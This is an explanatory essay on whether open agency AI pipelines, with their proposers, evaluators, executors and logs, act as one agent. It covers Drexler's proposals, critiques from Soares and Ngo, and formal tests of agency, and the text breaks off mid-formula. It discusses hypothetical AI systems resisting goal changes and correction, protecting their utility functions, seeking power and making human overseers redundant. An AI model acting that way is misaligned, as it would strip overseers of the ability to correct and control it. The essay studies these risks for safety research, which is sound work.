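# Whether an open agency pipeline as a whole behaves as a single agent

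## What is an open agency pipeline, and what would make it one agent?

An open agency pipeline organises AI systems and people so that no single system carries out a large task from start to finish. Some components draft plans, others criticise and score them, someone chooses one, other components carry it out, and the results inform the next round. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, described this arrangement in his 2023 post *The Open Agency Model*. "Agency" here means an organisation, as in "government agency". He contrasted the idea with the picture that had long dominated discussion of AI risk, in which one powerful agent forms goals, makes plans and acts on them.

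The dispute over such pipelines is mostly about whether the composite, meaning the pipeline, its people and the records it leaves behind taken as one system, behaves as though it had an aim. It might do so even though each component may do a narrow job and have no aim beyond it, so observers who agree about every component can still disagree about the composite.

### The steps of a plan cycle

A task enters the pipeline as a prompt. Generative models called proposers, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, turn the prompt into many different plans. Most of these plans are discarded. Drexler counts on this, and treats a plan as a suggestion until someone adopts it.

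Evaluators, which may be AI systems or people, next compare, criticise, score or veto the plans. Drexler's March 2023 follow-up, *Role Architectures*, assigns the choice of plan to humans, with AI systems evaluating and explaining the options. Executors carry out the approved plan in small increments, each within a set scope, schedule and budget. Monitoring components, separate from the executors, compare results with expectations, and people and planners revise the plan accordingly. A plan cycle is one round of proposing, evaluating, choosing, executing and assessing.

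Drexler contrasts the two pictures on four points:

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Internal to the agent, and by default they include power-seeking | Arrive from outside, as prompts to several generative models |
| Plans | Internal, possibly unreadable and in effect secret | Open to inspection; independent evaluators compare them and help select |
| Actions | The agent acts, possibly to overcome opposition | Various task-specific agents act in small increments |
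| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitors track results and guide revision |

He thinks the pattern suits work that already needs many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. It also resembles how large organisations run projects today.

The open agency model in the 2023 post describes roles and the relations between them, but leaves open which systems fill the roles. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so an extremely capable model could fill any or all of them. *Role Architectures* adds that similar roles may need only different prompts to the same model. Any safety the pipeline has therefore cannot come from the weakness of its parts. A diagram with five roles also does not guarantee five independent judgements, since one model could fill them all.

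In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, Drexler calls the same idea a "Structured Agency Architecture". He claims that it reduces risk, not that it eliminates it.

### A hospital group and its purchasing

Suppose a group of hospitals plans its purchasing each quarter in this way. The prompt is to write a plan that keeps every ward supplied for three months within a fixed budget. Several proposers, all language models, write thirty plans between them. Three evaluators score each plan, one for cost, one for safety and one for legality. The purchasing director, a human, reads the five plans with the best combined scores and picks one. Executors, each with a spending limit, then negotiate with suppliers, place orders and schedule deliveries. At the end of the quarter, another component logs the prices paid, any shortages, complaints from the wards, and the director's reasons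 for rejecting the other plans. The next quarter's proposers read this log before they write their plans.

Suppose three evaluators all give high ratings to a plan that moves all dialysis supplies to one cheap vendor. Those ratings make up the plan's approval score, but they don't determine whether the filters arrive in March and work, which the director learns later or not at all. Evaluators are useful because their ratings often match the outcome, but nothing in the pipeline guarantees a match. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler makes a related point about AI development as a whole. He writes that the process favours systems for their *perceived* value and that this can do serious harm without any rogue agent.

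Selection pressure is how strongly a process favours high-scoring candidates over typical ones. If the proposers write three plans and the director takes whichever looks sensible, the pressure is weak, and the winning plan resembles an ordinary output of the models. If they write ten thousand and only the top five by score reach her, the pressure is strong, and what she reads depends much more on the scoring than on what a proposer would typically write. Her choice among the five adds only a little more pressure, even though it is the step that looks most like a decision.

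The log is part of the carried-over state, which is whatever one plan cycle leaves for the next, including memory, templates, prompts, budgets and signed contracts. Drexler is wary of such state. He prefers "episodic" use of language models, in which each task is an independent trial that starts from the same fixed model and leaves no trace in it. In *Role Architectures*, he concedes that some tasks need lasting storage, which breaks the independence of the trials, and says the stored material should then be interpretable enough for people to audit its sources and uses. He expects that this may be hard to achieve without some loss of capability.

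Carried-over state also appears outside the hospital example. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes LLM agents in general as a learned core joined to engineered software, with the control state and policies held outside the core. If that is right, even a thorough inspection of the models alone would miss part of what controls the hospital pipeline.

### Four properties in place of one word

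The word "agent" covers too many things for "Is it an agent?" to be a useful question about an open agency pipeline. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A system can therefore be strong in some of these capacities and weak in others. Chai and Railton add that an organised group can consist of agents and also be capable of agency in its own right, so the fact that a pipeline has parts does not show whether the pipeline is itself an agent.

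A unified agent here is a system whose behaviour is well predicted by one consistent goal that it pursues over time. The worry about such an agent concerns four properties, and a system can have any of them without the others.

**The whole searches for outcomes.** An optimizer searches through possibilities for those that score high on some objective. The hospital pipeline generates thirty plans, scores them and keeps the best, which looks something like a search. It can look like one even if no proposer searches for anything and each just writes the kind of plan that its training makes likely.

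**It has one consistent goal.** If cost decides the hospital group's purchases in one quarter, safety in the next, and the director's irritation with a supplier in the third, then no single goal predicts what the group buys. Conversely, parts with different goals can act together as if they shared one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an example from a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to get high predictions from the critic. Neither maximises the reward itself, yet the pair behaves as if it did. Under the paper's behavioural criterion, a group counts as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts them. The paper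 also provides a formal test for this.

**The goal persists across plan cycles.** The hospital pipeline could pursue low prices all winter and then, on a new prompt in April, pursue reliable delivery instead. That would be goal-directed behaviour, but the goal would be short-lived. If the log contains three years of praise for savings, however, and the proposers rely on it, low prices may go on shaping the plans whatever the April prompt specifies. Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that knowledge and skill can continue without any continuing self, as when a fleet of deployed systems pools what each has learned though no individual system lasts. This is a fair point about selves, but it leaves open whether a goal can persist. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers software agents that can swap memories, download skills and rewrite their personalities, and proposes that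 for some purposes it might be better to count such processes as "teleological threads", distinguished by their final values. Counted that way, the hospital group could replace every model in its pipeline over a year and still have the same agent, provided that the goal stayed the same.

**The whole resists having its goal changed.** Suppose the director announces that low price no longer comes first. The next batch of plans may reflect this. Or the plans that reach her may keep the old priority under new wording, or last year's plan may have locked the group into a five-year contract with heavy penalties for leaving. The old priority can persist in these ways without any component intending it. But every organisation has inertia, and a contract that happens to be awkward to leave doesn't by itself show that the system is defending its goal. The resistance is worrying when plans are selected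 *because* they make later correction harder, or when the system would find a new way to block the correction if someone removed the old one.

### Why the fourth property matters most

A system with the first three properties and a bad goal can do plenty of damage, but people can still notice the damage and change the goal, which changes the system's behaviour. Resistance prevents that correction, however the goal went wrong, so a designer who could rule out only one of the four properties should rule out resistance.

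There is also an argument that a system with the other features of an agent will tend to resist changes to its goals. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in future, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from altering them. For software, he considers this more fundamental than survival, since a program can copy itself and need not care about any particular copy. The argument covers only final goals, because a sensible agent revises its subgoals all the time. Bostrom allows exceptions even for final goals, since an agent might openly adopt a new one so that others can trust it in a deal. Omohundro (2008) had reached a similar view in *The basic AI drives*, that almost all systems of the kind he analyses will protect their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes they act on, from modification.

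Goal-content integrity is one case of instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help achieve most goals. In the hospital group, a larger reserve fund, wider purchasing authority and exclusive contracts would help with nearly any aim. How much follows from this is contested. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he cares about other things too. A pipeline with a legality evaluator has at least a rough counterpart to those other concerns. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents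 pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it predicts much unless we know the agent's final goals or the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Drexler thinks the convergence arguments are often correct when their conditions hold. They apply to systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he denies that bounded tasks meet this condition, because finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended aim. This seems right for an executor ordering surgical gloves. It is much less obvious for the composite, which finishes one quarter's assignment and begins the next with the existing log available. Much of the disagreement is about whether a chain of bounded tasks can add up to an unbounded one.

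Being an agent does not by itself make a system dangerous. Chai and Railton call a robot vacuum cleaner a low-level agent, since it learns a map of the room, checks the floor for dust and switches itself on and off. They also count a sponge larva, which swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. Drexler grants that single agents can be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as driving a car. The vacuum cleaner is safe because it can do little and does not resist when its owner switches it off. Its harmless goal matters less, and Omohundro warned specifically against assuming that a system with a harmless goal is harmless. A hospital pipeline that steadily looked for lower prices, and stopped when the director told it to, would be useful, and it would be an agent by most definitions.

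### Three answers

Drexler and other proponents hold that dividing the roles removes the dangerous kind of agency, because goals arrive as prompts, tasks end, and people can discard any plan. Critics reply that this agency only moves from a single model to the whole pipeline or to the search for effective plans. A third view is that the division limits what the whole pipeline can do only if certain conditions hold, such as that evaluators make different mistakes from proposers and that people can read and reset any state that carries over.

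## Why do proponents say that dividing the roles removes the dangerous agent?

Drexler made the fullest case for dividing the roles in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), four years before the open agency model. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future in which people get superhuman work from a large collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task within a set time and budget. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection can keep extending its range. In time it could do everything that people expect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to handle nearly all human intellectual work, without anyone building such a system. The proposers, evaluators and executors of a pipeline are services in this sense.

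In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gives machine translation as an example of a service. A translation system improves as it learns more about history, chemistry and human motives, because books are about these things. However much it knows, it only receives one string of characters and returns another. Drexler counts this as superintelligence without agency. He accepts that some services are agents, such as a self-driving car, which plans and acts. His argument is about what many such services amount to together.

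### Rational parts need not make a rational whole

People in AI safety had widely assumed that a system made of rational AI agents would act as a single agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern might seem to support this assumption. It shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The argument is that if very capable systems choose consistently, they are utility maximisers, and so is anything built from them.

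Drexler first answers for a single service, arguing that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it takes more than one choice to be inconsistent. A translation service can therefore satisfy the theorem, however much it knows, while its objective extends no further than the sentence it is translating. Drexler also draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. That includes small, short-lived goals.

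He then argues that even if every member of the collection maximises a utility function, there is no standard way to combine these functions into one for the group. In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each agent chooses rationally and they all end up worse off than they could have been. A single agent that maximised any sensible combination of their utilities would have chosen the better outcome, so the group is not such an agent. Some of this conflict is deliberate in a pipeline, where a cost evaluator and a safety evaluator are supposed to disagree.

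Drexler's more basic objection is that modeling the pipeline as a single entity assumes people can't choose which of its agents to talk to. Someone dealing with several agents can talk to one of them or to its competitor. The hospital director, for example, can ask the safety evaluator about a plan without going through the proposer that wrote it.

This shows that a system of rational parts *need not* act as one agent, which is weaker than showing that it won't. The actor and critic described earlier have different objectives, yet the pair behaves like a single reward maximiser. Separate access to the parts gives the director a means of control, but a supplier who sees only the orders may be dealing with an equally single-minded buyer whether or not the roles are divided. In his report, Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services into a full agent, that evolution has produced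 powerful agents from simpler systems, and that coupled services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and calls for research on the conditions under which such behaviour emerges.

Another part of the 2019 argument has held up less well. Drexler reasoned that strong optimization for a bounded task removes whatever the task doesn't need, much as a race car can't carry a load of passengers, so an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. But large language models now translate, plan and write code with the same parameters. Efficiency has not made models narrow, at least not those likely to fill a pipeline's roles. Drexler's later versions of the argument rely on restricting what a component is allowed to do rather than on limits to its abilities.

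### Four problems of AI safety, for agents and for agencies

Drexler's 2023 post compares agents with agencies on four standard problems. The first is corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by the people in charge of it. An agent may defend its goal, but people can change a proposer's goal by writing a different prompt. *The Resource Frame* adds that corrigibility isn't a problem when the plans include continuing revision.

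This is convincing for a proposer that starts afresh each time, but a new prompt doesn't change the hospital group's log or contracts. Corporations have the same problem on a larger scale, since their goals can be notoriously hard to change even though no single mind holds them.

The comparison favours the agency on interpretability because its plans can be inspected. Executors need instructions they can follow, and evaluators can reject a badly explained plan. Drexler does not extend this claim to the process behind the plan. In a forum comment, he agrees that humans cannot always understand messages in human language, and says that interpretability matters more for the proposals themselves than for how they develop. So the hospital director could read every clause of a contract and still not know why the proposers favoured that vendor, or what the twenty-five plans she never saw had in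 common.

Drexler's argument about power seeking relies on the contrast between open-ended goals and bounded tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, since people can also give a single agent a deadline and a budget. The bounds provide the safety, and a pipeline is one convenient way to impose them. But the bounds don't prevent plans that gather power openly, within budget and with everyone's approval.

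Drexler argues that an open agency gives people more chances to align AI systems, meaning to match the systems' aims to what people want. People might have only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent, but they continue to develop and direct the many systems in an agency. This advantage depends on corrigibility, meaning that the pipeline still accepts people's corrections.

Drexler expects leaders to want to keep this control. In the 2018 talk, he picks a hard case, a military commander with superhuman planning systems. The commander would ask for options that trade off the effect on opposing forces against civilian deaths and international opinion, and then choose among them himself rather than let a system guess his priorities. Strategy unfolds slowly enough to leave him time for this.

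Drexler concludes from his comparison only that separate roles, small steps and readable plans make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic. He still lists the emergence of dangerous agents among the threats an agency-centred world would face.

### What training selects for

The comparison on corrigibility assumes that a proposer has no goal of its own to defend. Much of *The Resource Frame* argues for that premise, on the principle that how a process selects determines what survives it. Evolution selects whole organisms. An organism that fails to maintain itself does not pass on its patterns, so every living animal descends from an unbroken line of successful reproducers, and its mental abilities developed because they served survival and reproduction.

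AI developers keep parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. They do not count a system's own persistence as success at any of these levels. A poor intermediate version of a model still provides information that guides the next training step, unlike an organism that dies early, which contributes nothing.

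Drexler argues that this process produces "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He compares such systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, often at the expense of fitness in the wild. He sees no use for a self with a drive to preserve itself, even on long projects. His structured agency architecture restricts the authority and resources of the systems that act but not their intelligence, and he writes that a smarter system is better in every role.

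Drexler concedes that language models learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive, seek power and pursue long-term aims, and that the models can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Goal-directed behaviour can also come from reinforcement learning (training by reward) in an interactive environment, from an architecture that maintains a goal over time, or from companies and their AI systems maximising profit. He calls all of this "contingent agency" and considers it more manageable than an inborn drive, because developers and governments can change the conditions that produce it. His example of harm without a rogue agent is social media, where companies optimise feeds for engagement and users end up addicted and polarised.

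The argument works well against the idea that anything intelligent must want to survive, but less well against instrumental convergence, which needs only a system that acts on a goal, not an evolved drive to survive. Drexler replies that a system can reason about final goals without acting on them. This is true, but the claim becomes harder to make about a model the more its developers train it to complete long tasks.

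The hospital group keeps the templates, prompts and scoring rules that seem to work and drops the others, so whole pipelines undergo selection too. A pipeline whose contracts make it expensive to replace will tend to outlast one that is easy to replace. Persistence can therefore affect which pipelines are selected, even though Drexler finds it missing from the training of models.

### Agency in separate pieces

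Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, who credit Drexler as a major inspiration, offer a more general way to think about dividing an agent. They start from four things that an agent normally has: a goal, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. Someone making tea, for example, wants the tea, knows where the kettle is, works out what to do and has the hands and legs to do it. A human being has all four together, but they can be separated, and people already get some of them from others.

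A person who consults a coach gets only the planning from the coach, and keeps the goal, the knowledge of the situation and the ability to act. A patient who goes to a doctor for tests and a prescription also gets the knowledge from the doctor. An employee who builds a website to a brief supplies skill and local knowledge, while the employer keeps the wider purpose. In the extreme case, a doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that AI could allow a much fuller separation of these roles, with "scaffolding", such as software and data formats, to connect them.

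Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's analysis makes Drexler's proposer more plausible. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, so planning for a goal doesn't require having the goal. This is less certain for very strong planners. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas acknowledge that it may be difficult in practice to build a powerful general planner without it becoming somewhat goal-directed and acquiring an ulterior motive that distorts its plans.

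The same analysis makes it harder to argue that dividing the roles stops the whole from being an agent. One of its examples is a publicly traded company. The company comes with a goal, shareholder value, and its board does the planning, partly on information from employees. The company itself takes the formal actions, such as appointing a chief executive. The four capacities are not all held in one place, but together they make up a functioning agent.

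The hospital pipeline fits this description closely. Its prompt supplies the goal, its log and supplier records provide situational awareness, its proposers plan, and its executors act. Dividing these capacities can prevent any single component from being a complete agent, but not the pipeline as a whole, because the pipeline exists to combine them. The division does let people read what passes between the components and stop it.

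### Too weak to matter, or too strong to be safe

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, doubted in 2022 that dividing the roles avoids the hard part of alignment. He wrote his reactions to several safety proposals as conversations with imaginary versions of their proponents, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. He told the imaginary Drexler that either the separate services lack the core of intelligence and are irrelevant, or one of them contains enough AGI to bring the whole alignment problem with it. Soares thinks calling that system a "proposer" would not make it safer, because he expects its abilities to generalise at some point far beyond its training while its good behaviour fails to keep up.

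Drexler replies that he never assumed the services would be weak. He argues that safety comes from the structure around them, including conditions that he thinks make collusion between superintelligent systems fragile. In effect, he accepts that a single component may be as capable as Soares fears, but denies that this alone recreates the whole problem.

The two sides disagree about whether a system can plan at a superhuman level without pursuing ends of its own. Drexler's translation example is of limited help here, because a translator never has to work out how to bring something about, which is nearly all a proposer does.

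Soares also predicts that undivided systems will gain abilities so quickly that they end the world before people using divided systems can stop them. If he is right, pipelines would fail to protect anyone, but that would not be evidence that a pipeline is itself a dangerous agent.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes a similar dilemma as a matter of degree in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo concedes more to Drexler than Soares does. He is sympathetic to the forecast that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI exists, and he considers a superintelligence made of services significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

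Ngo doubts that AI services would be competitive, and his first example is the task of writing his own comments on Drexler's ideas. He had to keep a general impression of those ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he could not see how several services would share that impression. The services model needs each part to have a known task, but Ngo expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to outperform those with divisions that people can understand. He points out that without known tasks, one could call each lobe of the brain a service, and this would not make the person any safer.

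Since 2019, single models have taken on a very wide range of tasks, much as Ngo expected, but in many systems built from them the parts still exchange ordinary text. This may not last, since Drexler himself sees strong advantages in replacing words with more expressive numerical codes.

Ngo is also less confident that people will keep the final choice. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on another system's execution of it, adds only delay. If the company removes the executive, the narrow systems consolidate into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models. The hospital group could get there gradually, because if the director picks the top-scoring plan for twelve quarters in a row, someone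 will eventually ask why she still needs to read the plans.

Ngo's point about an overseer applies most directly to pipelines. Some component has to combine the services for each new task. To do this well, it needs a broad understanding of the world, and it has to keep working for as long as a complex plan takes to carry out. If that component has a goal, it can use all the other components to pursue that goal, however narrow they are. In the hospital group, this component would be whatever decides how many plans to request, how to weigh the evaluators' scores and which executors get which budgets. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, but neither he nor Drexler has shown whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

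### What one workable design would prove

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that the burden of proof is unequal. His opponents must show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in *all* sufficiently capable AI, while he needs to show only that capable systems remain bounded and steerable under *some* architectures and ways of developing them. One good example would be enough to refute his opponents' claim.

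The logic is sound, and it refutes the claim that capability guarantees a dangerous agent. But few critics rely on a claim that strong. Soares says what he mostly expects to happen, and Ngo argues about what efficiency and competition will favour. Even if a safe design exists, people might not choose to use it, or its owners might gradually simplify it into an unsafe one, so the existence claim doesn't resolve either critic's concern.

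The existence claim also needs its own support. Human organisations carry out large projects by separating planning, choice, action and assessment, but this doesn't show that people could still steer such a system if some of its parts were far more capable than they are. Drexler acknowledges that his essay doesn't provide detailed architectures or explain how they would avoid the ways problematic agency could arise.

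Even a proven design would show only that safety is possible. To judge her particular pipeline, the director needs evidence about its own models, log and contracts. At a minimum, that evidence would have to show whether the evaluators catch the proposers' mistakes and whether next quarter's plans really change when she changes the goal.

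## How can one test whether a system of parts is an agent?

Researchers have proposed several tests for agency that make no assumptions about minds, and four of them suit a whole pipeline as well as a single model. The first measures how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour, and the second measures how that behaviour changes when its consequences change. The third assesses the system's abilities, and the fourth measures how much better the system's future can be predicted from the whole than from its parts. The hospital pipeline can pass one test and fail another, and the result depends partly on where the tester draws the pipeline's boundary.

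### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people explain things by taking different stances towards them. In the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. An observer can take either stance towards anything, but one usually works better. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. Dennett's borderline case is the thermostat, since "switch on when the room is cold" and "keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple.

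Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. Their observer has two families of models. Device models go straight from inputs to outputs, while agent models name a goal and work out which actions would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer gives each family a prior probability of one half, works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

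P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent models) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent models) + P(behaviour | device models)]

The experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, while in the agent models it headed for a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device models made its path much more probable than the agent models did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent models made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device models did. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36.

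The most useful case for judging a pipeline is the one in which the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device models explained this path better than agent models that had to keep one goal throughout, but agent models that allowed occasional changes of goal explained it much better than the device models. A hospital group that pursues low prices all winter and reliable delivery from April could produce the same split result. Running both versions of the test therefore helps to distinguish whether a system has a goal at a given time from whether it keeps that goal across plan cycles.

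To run the test, the director would need to compare the goal of paying as little as possible with a mechanical rule, such as "reorder what we bought last quarter from the same suppliers". In quiet quarters, the two predict much the same purchases, so she would learn more from quarters in which a new supplier undercuts the old ones. The answer also depends on which goals and rules she includes, because a pipeline with an aim she had not thought of might look like a complicated device.

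Predicting a system's behavior by treating it as an agent doesn't show whether the system searches for outcomes. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of the networks inside AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play at a high level by reacting to the board without looking ahead. "It wants to win" is still a far simpler description than a list of the network's weights. Such predictions also don't show how many parts a system has. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2026) describes IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a coalition of question-answering components that competed to produce the highest-scoring response. An opponent would still have been wise to treat Watson as one player trying to win.

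### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A policy here is the rule by which a system turns the information it has into actions. The paper uses the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe to show what a test based only on actual behaviour can miss. The rock holds back water as well as a purpose-made plug, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would change them if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

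Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts choosing left. It also does so if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

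Two further checks show what the mouse wants. In the first, the experimenter makes the mouse land in the same square whatever it chooses. The mouse should then stop responding to where the cheese is. In the second, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse should then stop responding to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Each change has to last long enough for the mouse to learn about it, because the mouse can't adapt to a single unexpected slip.

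### The dialysis surcharge

Suppose the hospital group has bought all its dialysis supplies from one cheap vendor for several quarters. The vendor then adds a surcharge for exclusive orders, so buying everything from it costs more than splitting the order. Nobody edits the prompt, the models or the scoring rules.

In the first quarter after the change, the proposers read a log that still shows savings, so they write the same kind of plan. The evaluators approve it, the director picks it and the executors place the orders. The logging component records the high invoices. The next quarter's proposers read about the surcharge, and most of their plans split the order. The cost evaluator reads the same log and marks down the plans that don't split it. The director picks a split plan, so the group has changed its purchases because the consequences of those purchases changed.

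As a control, suppose the surcharge applied however the group divided its orders. Splitting them would then gain nothing, so a group that responds to consequences should carry on as before. If the pipeline behaves as described in both cases, it passes the causal test as a whole.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure varies one thing at a time and holds everything else fixed. Applied to the separate roles, it gives a different result:

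| Component | What it does about the surcharge if its inputs stay the same |
|---|---|
| Proposer | Writes the same kinds of plans, because its parameters are fixed |
| Evaluator | Gives the same plan the same score |
| Executor | Places the approved order within its limit |
| Logging component | Copies whatever figures it receives |

The adaptation comes from the loop that carries results back into the next quarter's plans, not from any of these components on its own. Kenton and colleagues find the same pattern in simpler systems. A thermostat doesn't adjust if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, but the thermostat together with its designers passes the test, because designers who knew of the swap would have built it differently. Most policies learned by reward-based training fail the test once developers freeze them, while the training process passes.

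The director passes the test, because a person who hears about the surcharge can choose differently. An executor that can receive a quote and reject it also passes. But if the executors only place orders and the director always follows a rule to take the top-scoring plan, every role fails the test and the system as a whole still passes.

Suppose the group now removes the feedback step. It deletes the log and gives the proposers the same prompt every quarter, and the director never learns what anything cost. The pipeline keeps paying the surcharge, so the composite fails the test. Its models are unchanged, but it no longer carries over the state that made it pass.

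Designers can easily leave some feedback in by accident. The director may see the invoices, or someone may retrain the cost evaluator each year on past purchases. Kenton and colleagues found a similar route in a proposal for safer recommendation systems that had seemed to rule out any incentive to influence users' opinions. The proposal scores recommendations by a model's predictions of users' clicks rather than by actual clicks. But developers commonly build such a model from past user data, in which case a change in how content influences people changes the predictions and therefore the recommendations.

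The causal test can also help identify the pipeline's goal. Suppose head office covers any overspending, so that prices no longer affect what the wards receive. If the pipeline still moves its orders whenever vendors change their prices, it is treating low prices as an end in themselves. The director could repeat the test in April, after a prompt that doesn't mention price, to find out whether the pipeline still has that goal.

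### Where the boundary goes

The result of the causal test depends on which variables the tester includes. In the actor-critic system described earlier, Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they include both the actor's choice and the critic's predictions. Only the critic responds directly to a change in what the actions bring about, while the actor responds through the critic. When they include fewer variables, they find one agent that tries to influence the reward. They consider both descriptions accurate.

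The same difficulty arises with the proposers. If the log counts as information they receive, a proposer that reads about a surcharge and writes a different plan is applying the same rule to new information, but if the proposer and the log count as one unit, that unit's rule has changed. One must therefore specify whether the proposer includes the log before judging whether it adapts, and the same is true of the pipeline.

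The method can also treat separate agents as one. When a human and a robot share one objective, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, an error that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct. It could likewise count several evaluators that each favour low prices as one agent, even if none of them considered the others.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the stronger criticism that Kenton and colleagues' method can give different answers for two models of essentially the same situation. In the mouse example, the method finds an agent if the model has explicit variables for how the cheese and the ice behave, and finds none if the model leaves them out. The paper returns to predictive accuracy as the basis for a measure, using ordinary causal models. This avoids the arbitrary choice of whether to include those variables, but the tester still has to decide what to count as the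 pipeline's behaviour. The causal test has a practical advantage for the hospital director, because she can make some of the changes herself.

### Agency as a set of abilities

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) divides the causal definition into three abilities. A system has "functional agency" if it can produce actions that serve some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour to keep serving the objective when that relation changes. Each ability comes in degrees. A thermostat produces actions but has no model of outcomes and doesn't adapt, so it lacks functional agency. A self-driving car has all three abilities to some degree.

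The hospital pipeline can produce actions, model their outcomes and adapt, even though no component has all three abilities. The proposers and executors produce the actions. The model of outcomes is spread across the proposers, which have general knowledge of how suppliers behave, and the log, which records what followed the group's actual purchases but not what would have happened under the plans the director rejected. Adaptation depends on the proposers and evaluators using the log.

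Miehling and colleagues argue that interaction can give a system a high degree of functional agency even when its parts have little. Components can act on the world through tools, compare the results with what they predicted, and tell one another how confident they are. The argument comes from a position paper that draws on psychology and neuroscience and reports no experiment of its own. Miehling and colleagues also stress that designers have to provide for these effects of interaction. A pipeline with tools, a log and messages between its components provides for at least some of them.

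Functional agency concerns means rather than ends. A pipeline could have a great deal of it and still take a new goal from the prompt every quarter, so the functional test detects the ability to pursue outcomes without showing that any one goal persists. But Miehling and colleagues see a way that a pipeline could come to choose some of its ends. When one component breaks a task into parts and assigns a part to another, it sets the second component's goal, so the two together have some autonomy over goals that neither has alone. As the chain grows, the human's original instruction constrains each further subgoal less. The hospital's prompt might lead to an instruction to secure dialysis supplies, which leads to another to obtain exclusive terms that the director never asked for.

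### Does the whole predict its own future?

The fourth test is to look for coordination in the data a group produces. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asks when a set of language models is more than a collection of individuals. His central idea is synergy, information that several variables give jointly but not separately. For example, you need to see both of two fair coin tosses to learn anything about whether they match.

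One of his measures compares the group's present state with the states of its members as predictors of the group's next state:

S = I(whole now; whole next) − sum over members of I(member now; whole next)

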